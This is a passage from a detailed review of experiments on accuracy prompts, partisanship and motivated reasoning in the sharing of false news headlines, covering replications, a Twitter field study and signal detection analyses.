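In all three experiments, people became less willing to share false headlines. In the first, average willingness fell from about 29 to 23 on the 100-point scale. The changes for true headlines were too small to distinguish from zero. Discernment at least doubled, but from a very low starting point.

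Rating a headline's humour had no detectable effect on discernment. Rating a headline's accuracy raised it by 5.4 points, and saying whether accuracy was important raised it by 3.8. The smaller effect of the second question is some evidence against the objection that people in the treatment group were only trying to look responsible, because a direct question about the importance of accuracy should encourage that more than a disguised question about one headline.

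Two other results fit the idea that the prompt made people apply what they already knew. The prompt reduced sharing most for the headlines other people had found least plausible, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.71 across headlines. In the two Mechanical Turk experiments, it also improved discernment more for concordant headlines than for discordant ones, the opposite of what we would expect if partisans were resisting it. The improvement was about twice as large for Democrats as for Republicans, but was distinguishable from zero for both.

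The second COVID-19 experiment used the same method on 856 people. The treatment group rated the accuracy of one headline unrelated to the virus before seeing 30 headlines about it, and the control group saw only the 30. Sharing discernment was 2.8 times as high with the prompt as without it. The ratio is large because the control group hardly distinguished true headlines from false ones. Pennycook and colleagues' figures imply a rise from about 2 points to about 6 on the 100-point scale. The effect did not depend detectably on party, scientific knowledge or CRT score.

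*Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach* pooled 20 prompt experiments and again found that prompts improved discernment. By contrast, Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021) repeated the COVID-19 experiment in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?* and detected a small effect only after a second round of recruitment.

### What the model can and cannot estimate

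To find out how much people value accuracy, Pennycook and colleagues fitted the model to the November 2017 and spring 2019 experiments. They used other people's ratings of how accurate, partisan and funny each headline was, and looked for the weights and attention probabilities that best reproduced the average willingness to share it. In the 2017 data, the weight on politics was clearly lower than the weight on accuracy. In the 2019 data, the two were statistically indistinguishable. The researchers estimated that, without a prompt, people considered accuracy 40% of the time in 2017 and 60% of the time in 2019. The model's predictions correlated with observed sharing at 0.86 and 0.80, respectively.

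This is better evidence against the preference account than the effect of the prompt alone. But the researchers fitted one set of weights to the average participant, so the results don't show whether some people put their party well above accuracy. The estimates of attention also depend heavily on the model's assumptions. In another version of the model, people are more likely to attend to the qualities they care about, which seems realistic. That version fitted the data exactly as well, and also suggested that people value accuracy at least as much as politics. By its estimate, however, people in the 2017 experiment considered accuracy 7% of the time, compared with 40% in the main version.

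A more basic difficulty is that the attention term a₁ and the preference β₁ appear in the formula only as a product. If a prompt makes people care more about accuracy, the effect on their average sharing will therefore look much like the effect of thinking about accuracy more often. Pennycook and colleagues separate the two by assuming that preferences are stable. They report that people who received the prompt gave the same answers as everyone else when asked, after the task, how important it was to share only accurate news. This is reasonable support, but the question measures what people say about their values in general and may not capture how much weight they gave accuracy when deciding about a particular headline.

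### A private message on Twitter

Survey participants know that researchers are watching, and they don't post anything. The last study in the Nature paper avoided both problems. Pennycook and colleagues identified 136,379 Twitter users who had retweeted links to Breitbart or Infowars, two right-leaning sites that professional fact-checkers rated as highly untrustworthy. Twitter allowed an account to send private messages only to its followers, so the researchers created accounts with harmless names such as "CookingBot" and followed the users. About 8% followed back. After the researchers excluded probable bots and people who posted too few or too many news links, 5,379 users remained.

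Each user received a message that thanked them for following and asked how accurate a single non-political headline was. The researchers expected few replies, but reading the question should be enough to bring accuracy to mind. They used a stepped-wedge design, in which participants receive the treatment on different, randomly chosen dates. Each day, they compared users who had just received the message with users who had not yet received it. Because users were assigned to the groups at random and both groups were tweeting on the same day, a big news story should not have biased the comparison.

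The researchers then looked at links to 60 news sites over the next 24 hours and scored each link by how much the fact-checkers trusted the site. Infowars had a score of 0.02, Breitbart 0.16, Fox News 0.39 and the New York Times 0.93. Before the message, the average link scored 0.34. On days when users would post any such links, the message raised the average score by an estimated 4.8%, to about 0.36. Users linked relatively more often to sites such as the New York Times and less often to sites such as Breitbart. A measure of discernment, the number of links to mainstream sites minus the number to misleading ones, was 2.8 times as high after the message.

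The improvement came from retweets without comment, which made up 72% of the data. Pennycook and colleagues found no improvement in posts where users had written something themselves. They had expected this, because people who stop to write a comment have probably already thought about the story. The number of other tweets people posted did not detectably change either.

A change of 0.02 is small, but the effect on people who read the message may be larger, because the researchers could not tell who had read it, or when, and so counted everyone from the moment they sent it. Reductions in sharing can also add up as stories pass from one user to the next. In the researchers' simulations of networks of 1,000 users, a 10% fall in each user's probability of sharing a false story cut the number of people who saw it by 10% to 40%, depending on the network.

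Twitter blocked some of the researchers' accounts partway through the experiment, so some messages were never sent. The researchers had registered several analysis plans in advance, but later realised that none would give valid causal estimates, because the plans ignored days on which a user posted no news links. They instead ran 192 reasonable analyses and reported that 82% showed a statistically significant improvement. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on one convenient choice of analysis, but the analyses all use the same data, so they are not independent confirmations.

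The experiment is also better evidence about slanted news than about fabricated news, because before the message 45.7% of the links went to hyperpartisan sites and only 0.9% to sites that publish fake news. The scores apply to whole sites, not to individual articles. The experiment had no comparison message on another subject, such as whether a headline was funny, so any unexpected question from a stranger might have made users more careful. Later trials on Facebook and Twitter delivered prompts as advertisements.

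Since the users did not know they were in a study, they can't have been trying to please the researchers, but they may have been thinking about their reputations. A question about accuracy from another account could remind a user that followers notice what they post and that some will recognise a false story.

### Dividing 30 shared falsehoods between three explanations

The experiments so far suggest that inattention causes some sharing of false content. To estimate how much, Pennycook and colleagues used an August 2017 experiment with a much stronger treatment. People in the treatment group had to consider accuracy because they rated the accuracy of every headline immediately before saying whether they would share it. The control group only answered the sharing question. The main analysis covers 398 people from Mechanical Turk who said they were willing to share political content.

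For every 100 decisions about false headlines, people in the control group would share roughly 30 and people in the treatment group about 15. The researchers attribute the difference to inattention because the control group's 15 extra shares disappear once people have to think about accuracy.

People would share the other 15 headlines even after considering whether they are true. They have just rated about 10 of these as accurate, and the researchers count those as confusion. They have rated the remaining 5 or so as inaccurate and would share them anyway, as the preference account describes.

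| Explanation | How the researchers count it | Out of 30 shared falsehoods | Published estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inattention | Shared without the ratings but not with them | About 15 | 51.2% | 38.4% to 62.0% |
| Confusion | Shared with the ratings, and rated accurate | About 10 | 33.1% | 25.1% to 42.4% |
| Preference | Shared with the ratings, and rated inaccurate | About 5 | 15.8% | 11.1% to 21.5% |

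If C is the fraction of false headlines shared in the control group and T the fraction shared in the treatment group, inattention accounts for (C − T) ÷ C of false sharing. Confusion accounts for T ÷ C multiplied by the proportion of false headlines that the treatment group shared and rated as accurate, out of all the false headlines it shared. Preference accounts for T ÷ C multiplied by the proportion it shared but rated as inaccurate.

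The percentages describe decisions to share rather than people, so the 15.8% might come from many people who occasionally share something they doubt or from a few who do so often. The difference between the estimates for inattention and confusion was not statistically significant (p = 0.098), so the experiment did not establish that inattention matters more. Pennycook and colleagues had registered a simpler analysis and thought of this one only after collecting the data. However, they recruited participants in two rounds and found very similar percentages in each.

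The larger problem is that the confusion category includes everyone who rated a false headline as accurate, even people who believed it through motivated reasoning. Someone who believed the caravan story because it suited their party would count as confused, just like someone who believed it because they knew little about the border. The low figure for preference is therefore no evidence against Kahan's theory, which is about belief. If partisan motives produced 5 of the 10 sincere mistakes, as well as the 5 falsehoods that people shared knowingly, they would account for 10 of the 30 shared falsehoods.

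People may also adjust their accuracy ratings to fit what they want to share. Someone eager to share a doubtful story can call it "somewhat accurate", which the researchers counted as accurate. Sharing driven by preference would then be counted as confusion.

The estimate for inattention depends on a stronger assumption, that rating every headline changes only what people attend to. A person who has just told a researcher that a story is "not at all accurate" may be embarrassed to say next that they would share it. In the control group, the same person could have said they would share the story without admitting they knew it was false. The method would count this difference as inattention. If embarrassment explained 5 of the 15 headlines that people stopped sharing, then inattention, confusion and preference would each account for 10 of the 30. The disguised single-headline prompt is much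 less open to this objection, but it had a smaller effect and can't supply the percentages.

*Curtailing False News, Amplifying Truth* (Guriev, Henry and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment by four economists on 3,501 American Twitter users during the 2022 midterm election campaign. The users saw four political tweets, two of them false, and were asked whether they wanted to share one on their own accounts. Among those who received no treatment, 28% chose a false tweet. Among those who first had to assess the accuracy and political slant of all four tweets, only about 14% did. Sharing of the true tweets did not change. Sharing of false content also fell by about half in Pennycook and colleagues' experiment, but this kind of result can be interpreted in very different ways.

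Guriev and colleagues explain the fall without appealing to inattention to accuracy. In their model, people share political news to persuade others, to show which side they are on, and to keep a reputation for being well informed. Assessing the tweets could reduce false sharing by changing what people believe about them, by making reputation matter more in the decision, or by making sharing take more effort. The researchers estimated that changes in belief contributed almost nothing, and that reputation and effort explained nearly all of the effect. Effort seems to matter by itself, since adding an extra click to confirm the choice cut false sharing by 3.6 percentage points.

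The two explanations overlap, because thinking about one's reputation is one way of attending to accuracy, but they differ on what a treatment changes. Pennycook and colleagues assume that people's preferences stay the same while their attention shifts, whereas Guriev and colleagues estimate that people give more weight to reputation and less to partisan aims. Neither team could observe motives directly, so both analyses rest on assumptions about them. The halving of false sharing is therefore better established than the claim that inattention was responsible for all of it.

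The percentages would probably differ with other headlines too. Snopes had already debunked the false headlines in this experiment, and many people could see that they were doubtful once they thought about it. More convincing falsehoods would fool more people even when they thought about accuracy, which would increase the share due to confusion. Bell and Buchner expect generative AI to have this effect, and warn that accuracy prompts may gradually stop working as people become less able to tell AI-generated misinformation from accurate news.

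## Replications and the dispute over partisans, 2021 to 2026

### Outside teams found smaller effects

The second COVID-19 experiment, in which rating one headline multiplied sharing discernment by 2.8, attracted a lot of press coverage. The Center for Open Science, which runs a large project to check published findings, invited Roozenbeek and colleagues to repeat the experiment. They followed the original procedure, and the original researchers supplied new headlines to replace outdated ones.

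The project's rules allowed two rounds. The first, with 701 people, had a 90% chance of detecting an effect three-quarters as large as the original. Discernment rose by only 0.5 points on the 100-point scale, which was indistinguishable from zero. The team then recruited another 882 people, and in the combined sample of 1,583 the gain was 1.5 points. This result is statistically significant (p = 0.017), but testing twice raises the risk of a false positive, and the analysis did not correct for that.

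Roozenbeek and colleagues describe the replication's effect as about half the original, because the prompt multiplied discernment by 1.4 instead of 2.8. Measured in points, the effect shrank more, from about 4 to 1.5. Most of the difference came from the control groups, which scored about 2 points in the original and 4 in the replication, while people who received the prompt scored 5 or 6 in both. The replication took place later in the pandemic, when people may have become more alert to false claims about the virus.

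The two experiments also improved discernment in different ways. Pennycook and colleagues had predicted in their registration that the prompt would make people less willing to share false headlines. Roozenbeek and colleagues say that it instead made people more willing to share true ones, and that the published paper did not mention the original prediction. In the replication, people became less willing to share false headlines, with no detectable change in their willingness to share true ones. Both results count as better discernment, but only the second means that fewer falsehoods circulate.

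*Reducing Affective Polarization Does Not Affect False News Sharing or Truth Discernment* (Calianos, Seo and colleagues, 2024) describes another outside test, run in May 2021 by the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and eight student co-authors. The prompt raised discernment by 2.8 points among people who share political news on Facebook or Twitter, but the gain was no longer significant once the team corrected for the number of tests they had run. In the broader group they had planned to analyse, the prompt had no detectable effect. They argue, reasonably, that people who never share political news were answering a hypothetical question.

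Pennycook and Rand pooled all 20 relevant prompt experiments that their group had run in the United States between 2017 and 2020, whatever their results, and analysed them all in the same way. This prevents researchers from publishing only their successes. Discernment rose by 3.8 points, or 72%. Average willingness to share false headlines fell by 10%, from about 34 to 31 on the 100-point scale, while willingness to share true headlines did not detectably change.

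| Test | Participants | Gain in sharing discernment (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roozenbeek and colleagues, first round | 701 | 0.5 | −1.6 to 2.6 |
| Roozenbeek and colleagues, both rounds | 1,583 | 1.5 | 0.3 to 2.7 |
| Calianos and colleagues, people who share political news | 782 | 2.8 | 0.3 to 5.3 |
| Pennycook and Rand, 20 experiments | 26,863 | 3.8 | 2.7 to 4.9 |

Pennycook and Rand think replication by outsiders matters less for online surveys than for laboratory work, since another team would run an identical questionnaire. But teams also choose the headlines and survey panels, and those choices matter. In the pooled data, the gain from the prompt averaged 3.0 points on panels that better match the US population, and was about 3 points larger on Mechanical Turk. The prompt probably improves what people say they would share, but only by a few points, which is less than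 the first experiments suggested.

### Who responds, and to which prompts

If people share falsehoods because they forget about accuracy, different reminders should work about equally well. *Developing an accuracy-prompt toolkit to reduce COVID-19 misinformation online* (Epstein and colleagues, 2021) compared eight treatments in a survey of 9,070 Americans. Some people rated the accuracy of one headline, some read four short tips on spotting false news, and some said how important it was to them to share only accurate news. Each raised discernment by about 3 percentage points. Rating a series of headlines, with feedback on whether each answer was right, raised it by about 6.

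The tips worked as well as the single headline, even though only the tips contained advice, which suggests that both worked mainly by bringing accuracy to mind. Telling people that more than 80% of earlier respondents thought accuracy was important had no detectable effect. This is some evidence that prompts don't work by making people want to look responsible, since a message about other people's standards should encourage that too.

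Other results are harder to explain by forgetfulness alone. Pennycook and Rand found that prompts helped people with high scores on the cognitive reflection test more than low scorers, even though high scorers were already better at sharing true headlines over false ones. If low scorers are the ones who don't stop to think, a reminder should have helped them most. A likely reason it didn't is that a prompt cannot give people the knowledge to judge a story. Epstein and colleagues also found larger effects among people who said they cared more about sharing accurate news. The inattention model predicts this result, but the result also means that prompts do least for the people the preference account describes.

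*Combating misinformation*, a megastudy, compared nine treatments in the same setting, including accuracy prompts, digital literacy tips and debunking. The 33,233 participants, all in the United States, saw true, false and misleading headlines about health and politics. A wide variety of the treatments improved people's ability to tell true headlines from the others, both when they judged accuracy and when they decided what to share, which makes the success of accuracy prompts look less distinctive. Since the treatments are supposed to work through different psychological mechanisms, an improvement after any one of them is only modest evidence that the mechanism it targets was the original problem.

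### The same test in 16 countries

Nearly all the early experiments took place in the United States. Arechar, Allen and colleagues, in *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents* (2023), recruited 34,286 social media users in countries including Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Nigeria and Russia. Each person saw 10 true and 10 false headlines about COVID-19. One group judged the headlines' accuracy. Three other groups said how likely they would be to share them, the first after rating an unrelated headline, the second after reading digital literacy tips, and the third without any treatment.

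In all 16 countries, people distinguished true from false headlines better when judging accuracy than when deciding what to share. The prompt improved sharing discernment on average, mostly by making people less willing to share false headlines. It was about twice as effective as the tips, but participants in every country rated the tips as more helpful.

The prompt's effect varied considerably between countries. It was larger where the gap between people's discernment in judging accuracy and their discernment in sharing was wider, with a correlation of 0.76. Arechar and colleagues take this as support for the inattention account, because a reminder should help most where people neglect accuracy most.

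Part of that correlation may be a statistical artefact. The researchers calculated both the gap and the prompt's effect by subtracting the discernment of the same untreated sharing group. If that group scored unusually low by chance in one country, both numbers would be too high there. Such errors would produce a positive correlation even if the gap and the effect were unrelated. The same problem affects Pennycook and Rand's finding that prompts worked better in experiments where the control group was less discerning.

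A comparison between headlines avoids this problem because a separate group of people judged their accuracy. As in the first US experiments, the prompt reduced sharing most for the headlines that seemed least accurate, with a correlation of 0.91 across the 45 headlines. Arechar and colleagues therefore do not expect prompts to help against falsehoods that people widely believe. Belief varied between countries, with participants in India believing false headlines more than twice as much as those in the United Kingdom did.

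### The claim that prompts barely work for conservatives

In the panels that better match the US population, Republicans were less discerning than Democrats in what they said they would share. Prompts that did not work for Republicans would therefore leave much of the problem unaddressed.

Roozenbeek and colleagues found some signs that the prompt worked less well for Republicans and Trump voters. It raised discernment by 2.0 points among Democrats and 0.8 among Republicans. The gain was 2.3 points among people who had not voted for Donald Trump in 2016 and 0.4 among those who had. Only the results for Democrats and for people who had not voted for Trump were statistically significant.

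Showing that the prompt worked for one party and not the other requires a test of the difference between its effects on the two. That difference was 1.2 points, with a margin of error of about 2.2 points on either side, judging by the published intervals. The effect could have been more than 3 points larger for Democrats, or 1 point larger for Republicans.

Comparing an effect between parties requires a very large sample. If the sample contains equal numbers from each party, the standard error of the difference between the parties' effects is about twice that of the overall effect. The difference may also be smaller than the overall effect. If it is half as large, detecting it with the same confidence takes about 16 times as many people as detecting the overall effect.

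In 2022 Steve Rathje, van der Linden and three colleagues combined several studies and wrote to the journal Psychological Science that accuracy prompts had "little to no effect" for American conservatives. Pennycook and Rand's pooled analysis, however, did not detect a weaker effect among people who described themselves as more conservative. The prompts did work less well for Republicans on Mechanical Turk, but they still raised discernment by 3.7 points among people there who preferred the Republican Party. On the panels that better match the population, Pennycook and Rand found no robust difference between the parties.

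They trust those panels more because Republicans on Mechanical Turk seem unusual. Republicans in the control groups there were no less discerning than Democrats about what they would share, unlike Republicans elsewhere.

### Seventy analyses by both sides

The two camps then analysed the same experiments together, in what is called an adversarial collaboration. Cameron Martel, Rand and Pennycook formed one team, and van der Linden, Rathje and Van Bavel the other. *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines* (Martel and colleagues, 2024) covers 21 experiments with 27,828 participants. Most of these experiments appear to be ones that Pennycook and Rand had already pooled, so the joint study settled disagreements about analysis more than it added new evidence.

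Researchers can reasonably define a Republican by party membership, ideology or vote. They can also differ on which participants to exclude and which kinds of prompt to count. The two teams ran the analysis with 70 combinations of these choices, so that neither could pick the version that suited it.

Van der Linden's team predicted that prompts would help Republicans less than Democrats, and considered the treatment in which people rate a single headline to be the critical test. The prediction was mostly right for that treatment. The other team considered all 70 analyses relevant. In half of them, prompts had a significantly weaker effect on Republicans or conservatives. But prompts improved their sharing discernment in all 70, which contradicts the stronger claim in the letter.

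The Cornell University news article *Collaboration finds accuracy 'nudges' decrease misinformation-sharing* (Fleischman, 2024) reports that the nudges reduced the sharing of false headlines by 3.3% to 14.6% among Republicans and by 7.6% to 19.1% among Democrats. Pennycook told Fleischman that the teams never agreed on whether the effect was really smaller for Republicans, and that any difference was too small to detect easily.

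The 70 analyses reuse the same participants, so they are not 70 separate confirmations that prompts work for Republicans. Half of them found a significant difference between the parties, but this does not mean that the chance of a real difference is 50%. If prompts worked equally well for both parties, only about 1 analysis in 20 would be expected to show a significant difference by chance, although a single fluke in the shared data could affect many analyses at once. The most likely explanation seems to be a real but small difference, which would show up in some analyses and not in others.

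Simulated participants are so far a poor substitute for real ones, though they would make larger samples cheaper. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave language models people's answers to more than 500 questions and had the models imitate those people in 19 new studies. The simulated answers correlated with the real ones at only 0.20 and were not significantly more accurate than answers based on demographic details alone. The models also stereotyped people and introduced ideological biases, which would be a particular problem in measuring how the parties differ.

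### What an effect among partisans can show

Prompts change what Republicans say they would share, which supports the inattention account. Party loyalty may still matter, because in Pennycook and colleagues' model even people who value politics more than accuracy can share less after a prompt.

Most of the willingness to share false headlines also remains after a prompt. In the pooled experiments, it fell only from 34 to 31 points. People may still be inattentive after a brief reminder, may believe the headlines, or may not mind that they are false. The size of the fall does not show which of these explains the remaining willingness.

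A weaker effect among Republicans would not prove that politics motivates them more strongly, because they might instead recognise fewer false headlines. Suppose a prompt makes members of both parties consider accuracy in an extra 10% of their decisions, and they then refuse to share any headline they recognise as false. If Democrats recognise 80% of false headlines and Republicans recognise 60%, sharing of false headlines will fall by up to 8 percentage points among Democrats and 6 among Republicans, even if both parties care equally about accuracy.

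Researchers have to change motives to learn about them, so Calianos and colleagues tried to reduce hostility between the parties before people said what they would share. Participants played a game in which they believed that someone from the other party was deciding how much money to give them. A computer actually gave them either $8 or nothing in each of two rounds, and told them that their party was one of the reasons. People who received $8 later reported less hostility towards the other party, relative to their own, than people who received nothing. The difference was equal to about seven years' growth in hostility among the American public.

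Reducing partisan hostility had no detectable effect on what participants were willing to share. Discernment was almost identical in the two groups. Willingness to share false headlines was 2.3 points higher in the less hostile group, with an interval from 0.9 points lower to 5.6 points higher. Calianos and colleagues conclude that efforts against false news should not focus on reducing partisan hostility.

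That advice is sensible for treatments of this size, but the experiment is weaker evidence about why people share. The game reduced hostility by only 0.15 standard deviations. If a reduction of one standard deviation would cut willingness to share false headlines by 5 points, this treatment would have cut it by about 0.75 points, an effect the experiment cannot rule out. Hostility is also only one partisan motive. People who don't dislike the other side may still share a doubtful story to help their own party or please their friends.

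### How long the effect lasts

Surveys can show whether a prompt's effect wears off over 20 or 30 headlines, but usually not whether it lasts until the next day. Eight of Pennycook and Rand's experiments recorded the order of the headlines. In those experiments, the prompt improved discernment by 6.5 points for the first four headlines and 4.5 points for the rest, with no clear decline among those later headlines.

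Roozenbeek and colleagues found a borderline decline in the effect across 30 headlines (p = 0.052). If their estimate is accurate, the gain fell from about 2.5 points at the first headline to 0.5 at the last. They warn that the effect may occur mainly in the first few headlines, as with other psychological priming, some of which fades within seconds. The experiment was too small to confirm this.

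Pennycook and Rand do not expect the effect of a single prompt to last long either, because attention shifts easily. They argue that a platform would have to keep reminding people, and that users might learn to ignore the reminders. Epstein and colleagues suggest switching between kinds of prompt to delay this.

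## Evidence for motives, rewards and habits, 2021 to 2026

In the pooled experiments, accuracy prompts reduced people's willingness to share false headlines by only about a tenth. Researchers who doubt the inattention account attribute much of the remaining sharing to partisan hostility, moral conviction, social rewards and habit. Some have compared people's survey answers with what they post, and others have tried to change people's motives to see how their sharing changes.

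### Hostile partisans on Twitter

*Partisan Polarization Is the Primary Psychological Motivation behind Political Fake News Sharing* (Osmundsen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) linked surveys of more than 2,300 American Twitter users to the news they had shared. Brookings' *How partisan polarization drives the spread of fake news* describes the two main explanations the study compared. The "ignorance" explanation is that people share false stories because they are inattentive or don't reflect enough. The "political polarization" explanation is that people share stories that help them attack the other side.

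Partisan feeling predicted who shared fake news, but scores on the cognitive reflection test did not. Dislike of the other party predicted sharing twice as well as attachment to one's own, according to a summary in *Inoculation reduces social media engagement with affectively polarized content*. Mosleh and colleagues found a small link between reflection and what people tweet, but they measured the average trustworthiness of the sites people linked to, not whether people shared fake news.

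Osmundsen's team told PsyPost, for *New study suggests that people share fake news on Twitter* (2021), that their data are correlational and that they are reluctant to make strong causal claims. Hostile partisans may share more false stories partly because they see more of them. Fake news made up a tiny part of the news reaching users connected mostly to Democrats, and a substantially larger part for those who mostly followed pro-Republican accounts. The experiment by Calianos and colleagues is also a reason for caution, because it reduced hostility slightly but found no change in sharing.

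Partisans may also share to please their followers. *Motivations to connect with like-minded audiences increase partisan sharing on social media* combines a study of 1,308 Twitter users with two experiments on 3,372 people. Participants shared news that suited their politics when they expected like-minded followers to approve, and held back when they might upset followers who disagreed. If so, a person could share a story with one audience but not another without changing their mind about whether it is true.

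### Sacred values and the wish for chaos

Pretus and colleagues studied 1,609 conservative Republicans in the United States and right-wing voters in Spain, groups whose partisan motives should be especially strong. Far-right Spaniards, and Republicans who identified strongly with Trump, were more willing to share false posts than other right-wing voters. The difference was greatest for posts about sacred values, which people refuse to trade for money or other benefits. Accuracy prompts and fact-checks did not detectably change what the far-right participants would share.

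The inattention model allows for devoted partisans who don't respond to accuracy prompts, since a prompt has no effect on someone who gives accuracy very little weight. These partisans may also believe the posts, in which case thinking about accuracy wouldn't stop them from sharing. The experiment is therefore good evidence that prompts don't work on an important group, but weaker evidence that the group knowingly shares falsehoods.

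Moral conviction seems to matter outside the far right too. *Moralization and extremism robustly amplify myside sharing* reports 12 experiments in which 6,989 people considered stories about gun control, abortion, immigration, and sex and racial equality. They preferred to share stories that favoured their own side, especially on issues where they held extreme views or saw the question as morally absolute. They did this with both true and false stories, which suggests that conviction affects which side's news people share more than it makes them prefer false stories.

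Petersen, Osmundsen and the political scientist Kevin Arceneaux propose a different motive, the "need for chaos". They argue that some people spread hostile rumours because they want to bring down the whole political order. They measure this need by whether people agree with statements about wanting to see society burn. Those who agree are more willing to share hostile political rumours, even after the researchers account for partisanship.

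This is the clearest case of the preference account, because someone who wants disorder may share a rumour without believing it or supporting the party it helps. But the evidence relies on survey answers, and a participant who ticks "agree" carelessly or as a joke will seem both to want chaos and to be willing to share anything. Osmundsen and colleagues found some support for this motive in their Twitter data, but much stronger support for partisan hostility.

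### Paying people to be accurate

In *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* (2023), Rathje and three colleagues tested whether offering partisans money for correct answers makes them better at judging headlines. It shouldn't help much if partisans misjudge headlines only because they know different things. The paper reports four experiments with 3,364 Americans. In the first, 462 people judged 16 headlines, half of them false. Half of the participants could earn a dollar for getting at least 15 right, or 50 cents for 13.

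Unpaid participants accepted an average of 1.91 more headlines that favoured their own party than headlines that favoured the other party. For paid participants the gap was 1.31, or 31% smaller. Payment raised the average number of correct answers only from 10.4 to 11.0. Most of the improvement came from true headlines that favoured the other party, which unpaid participants accepted 38% of the time and paid participants 52% of the time. Across the four experiments, payment had no detectable effect on belief in false headlines.

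This is better evidence for motivated reasoning than Kahan's experiment, because a payment gives people a reason to be right without telling them anything about the news. The payment may have worked partly by making people try harder, since they spent slightly longer on each headline. They may also have guessed what fact-checkers would say instead of giving their own opinion. To address that possibility, the fourth experiment included an unpaid group who read that most people value accuracy and that sharing false content harms one's reputation, and who were promised feedback on their answers. This group accepted 44% of true discordant headlines, compared with 35% in the control group and 49% among people paid for accuracy.

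In the second experiment, some of the 998 participants could instead earn money by predicting which headlines members of their own party would like. They made each prediction just before judging the headline's accuracy. The table shows how many more true headlines than false ones each group accepted, out of a possible eight.

| Payment for | True headlines accepted minus false ones |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.02 |
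| Predicting what one's party would like | 1.78 |
| Both predicting and judging accuracy | 2.42 |
| Judging accuracy | 3.01 |

The difference between the first two rows could be due to chance, but across the whole experiment, thinking about the party's reaction made people worse at telling true from false. It also made them slightly more willing to share news that favoured their party, whether true or false. Likes on social media offer a similar reward.

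Paying people to be accurate had less effect on what they shared. Sharing discernment improved in the first experiment but not in the other three, and the pooled gain was 0.10 standard deviations. The experiments show that motives affect what people say is true, mainly by making them reject unwelcome facts. They are much weaker evidence that motivated reasoning explains the spread of false stories.

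### Separating ability from bias

Someone may accept a false headline because they can't tell it from a true one, or because they accept almost anything that favours their side. Gawronski, Ng and Luke (2023), in *Truth Sensitivity and Partisan Bias in Responses to Misinformation*, separate the two with signal detection theory. If H is the proportion of true headlines a person accepts and FA the proportion of false ones, then

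d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. The measure d′ is the ability to tell true headlines from false ones, and c is the threshold for accepting a headline. A higher c means the person is harder to convince. Partisan bias is the threshold for discordant headlines minus the threshold for concordant ones.

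Suppose a reader accepts headlines at these rates:

| Headlines | True ones accepted | False ones accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concordant | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| Discordant | 60% | 20% | 1.09 | 0.29 |

The reader is equally good at judging both kinds but has a much lower threshold for accepting friendly ones. If training raised d′ to 2 without changing the thresholds, the reader would still accept 24% of friendly falsehoods but only 10% of unfriendly ones.

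Gawronski and colleagues ran four experiments with 2,423 Democrats and Republicans. They showed 60 headlines without naming the sources, because in many earlier experiments a dubious website's name could give away a false story. People asked to judge whether the headlines were true did fairly well. Among people asked whether they would share them, truth made no detectable difference. Partisan bias was large and about equal in both groups, although the researchers had expected a difference. Under the preference account, we would expect more partisan bias in sharing than in belief.

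The last experiment is harder for the inattention account to explain. Half of its 569 participants judged whether each headline was true just before saying whether they would share it, so they can hardly have forgotten about accuracy. Yet judging accuracy first improved d′ for sharing only slightly, and it remained far lower than d′ for their accuracy judgements.

The scoring may exaggerate this result. Since z has no finite value at 0%, the researchers replaced zeros with one-thirtieth. Someone who would share nothing therefore gets a d′ of 0, the same as someone who shares true and false headlines equally often. The researchers did not exclude people who never share political news, and such people would have lowered the average.

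Judging each headline first also reduced partisan bias in sharing, and this effect was larger than the gain in d′. People mainly became more reluctant to share headlines that favoured their own party. Gawronski and colleagues had predicted no such change, but it fits Pennycook and colleagues' model, in which people who think about accuracy have less attention left for politics.

Partisan bias was also a stronger and more reliable predictor of belief in falsehoods that suited people's politics than a low d′, meaning a poor ability to tell true from false. *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach* found a similar pattern for politicians' statements. A statement's agreement with a participant's politics had an effect of about 0.66 on belief but only 0.08 on the ability to tell true from false.

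Partisan bias causes less false belief overall than these results suggest, because it also makes people more likely to reject the other side's falsehoods. If the reader in the table had no partisan bias and a threshold of 0 for everything, they would believe about 29% of both kinds of false headline, compared with 40% of friendly ones and 20% of unfriendly ones with the bias. If they saw equal numbers of each, the total they believed would barely change. But on a feed where 80% of false stories were friendly, removing the bias would cut the proportion they believed from 36% to 29%.

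Bias can also do harm by making people reject the truth. Gawronski, Nahon and Ng (2024) argue in *Debunking Three Myths About Misinformation* that people are much more likely to doubt unwelcome truths than to believe welcome falsehoods. The payment experiments are consistent with this, since paying people mostly helped them accept true news that favoured the other party.

### Overconfidence or loyalty

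People may readily accept headlines that favour their side out of loyalty or because of strong prior beliefs. Gawronski favoured the second explanation, telling Dolan (2023) in *Truth sensitivity has a surprisingly minor role in misinformation susceptibility, study suggests* that his team had found very little evidence of wishful thinking. Partisan bias seemed to come from "overconfidence and a failure to recognize the limits of one's knowledge".

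The argument is that people who are too sure of what they already believe will be too quick to dismiss anything that contradicts it, even if they don't care which side is right. In the first of the four experiments, people who rated themselves better at spotting made-up news did judge more accurately, but they were also more biased (correlation 0.25). Another experiment boosted some participants' self-image and threatened others'. The threat should have increased bias if bias protects self-image, and the boost should have increased it if bias comes from overconfidence. Neither produced a detectable increase, although more confident participants again showed more bias.

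This was thin support for overconfidence, because the correlations came from exploratory analyses and appeared only when people judged truth, not when they decided what to share. In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025) then looked for links between bias and 15 personal characteristics, using political headlines and claims about COVID-19 vaccines. If loyalty causes bias, people with a strong need to belong should show more of it. If overconfidence does, narcissists should show more and intellectually humble people less. None of the characteristics was robustly associated with bias on both topics.

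The same laboratory has since produced strong evidence for loyalty. In *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026) report two experiments with 1,411 Americans that avoid the problem of prior beliefs. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, participants took a fake personality test that supposedly placed them on Team Spain or Team Greece, but the researchers assigned the teams at random. Participants then judged statements such as "Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece".

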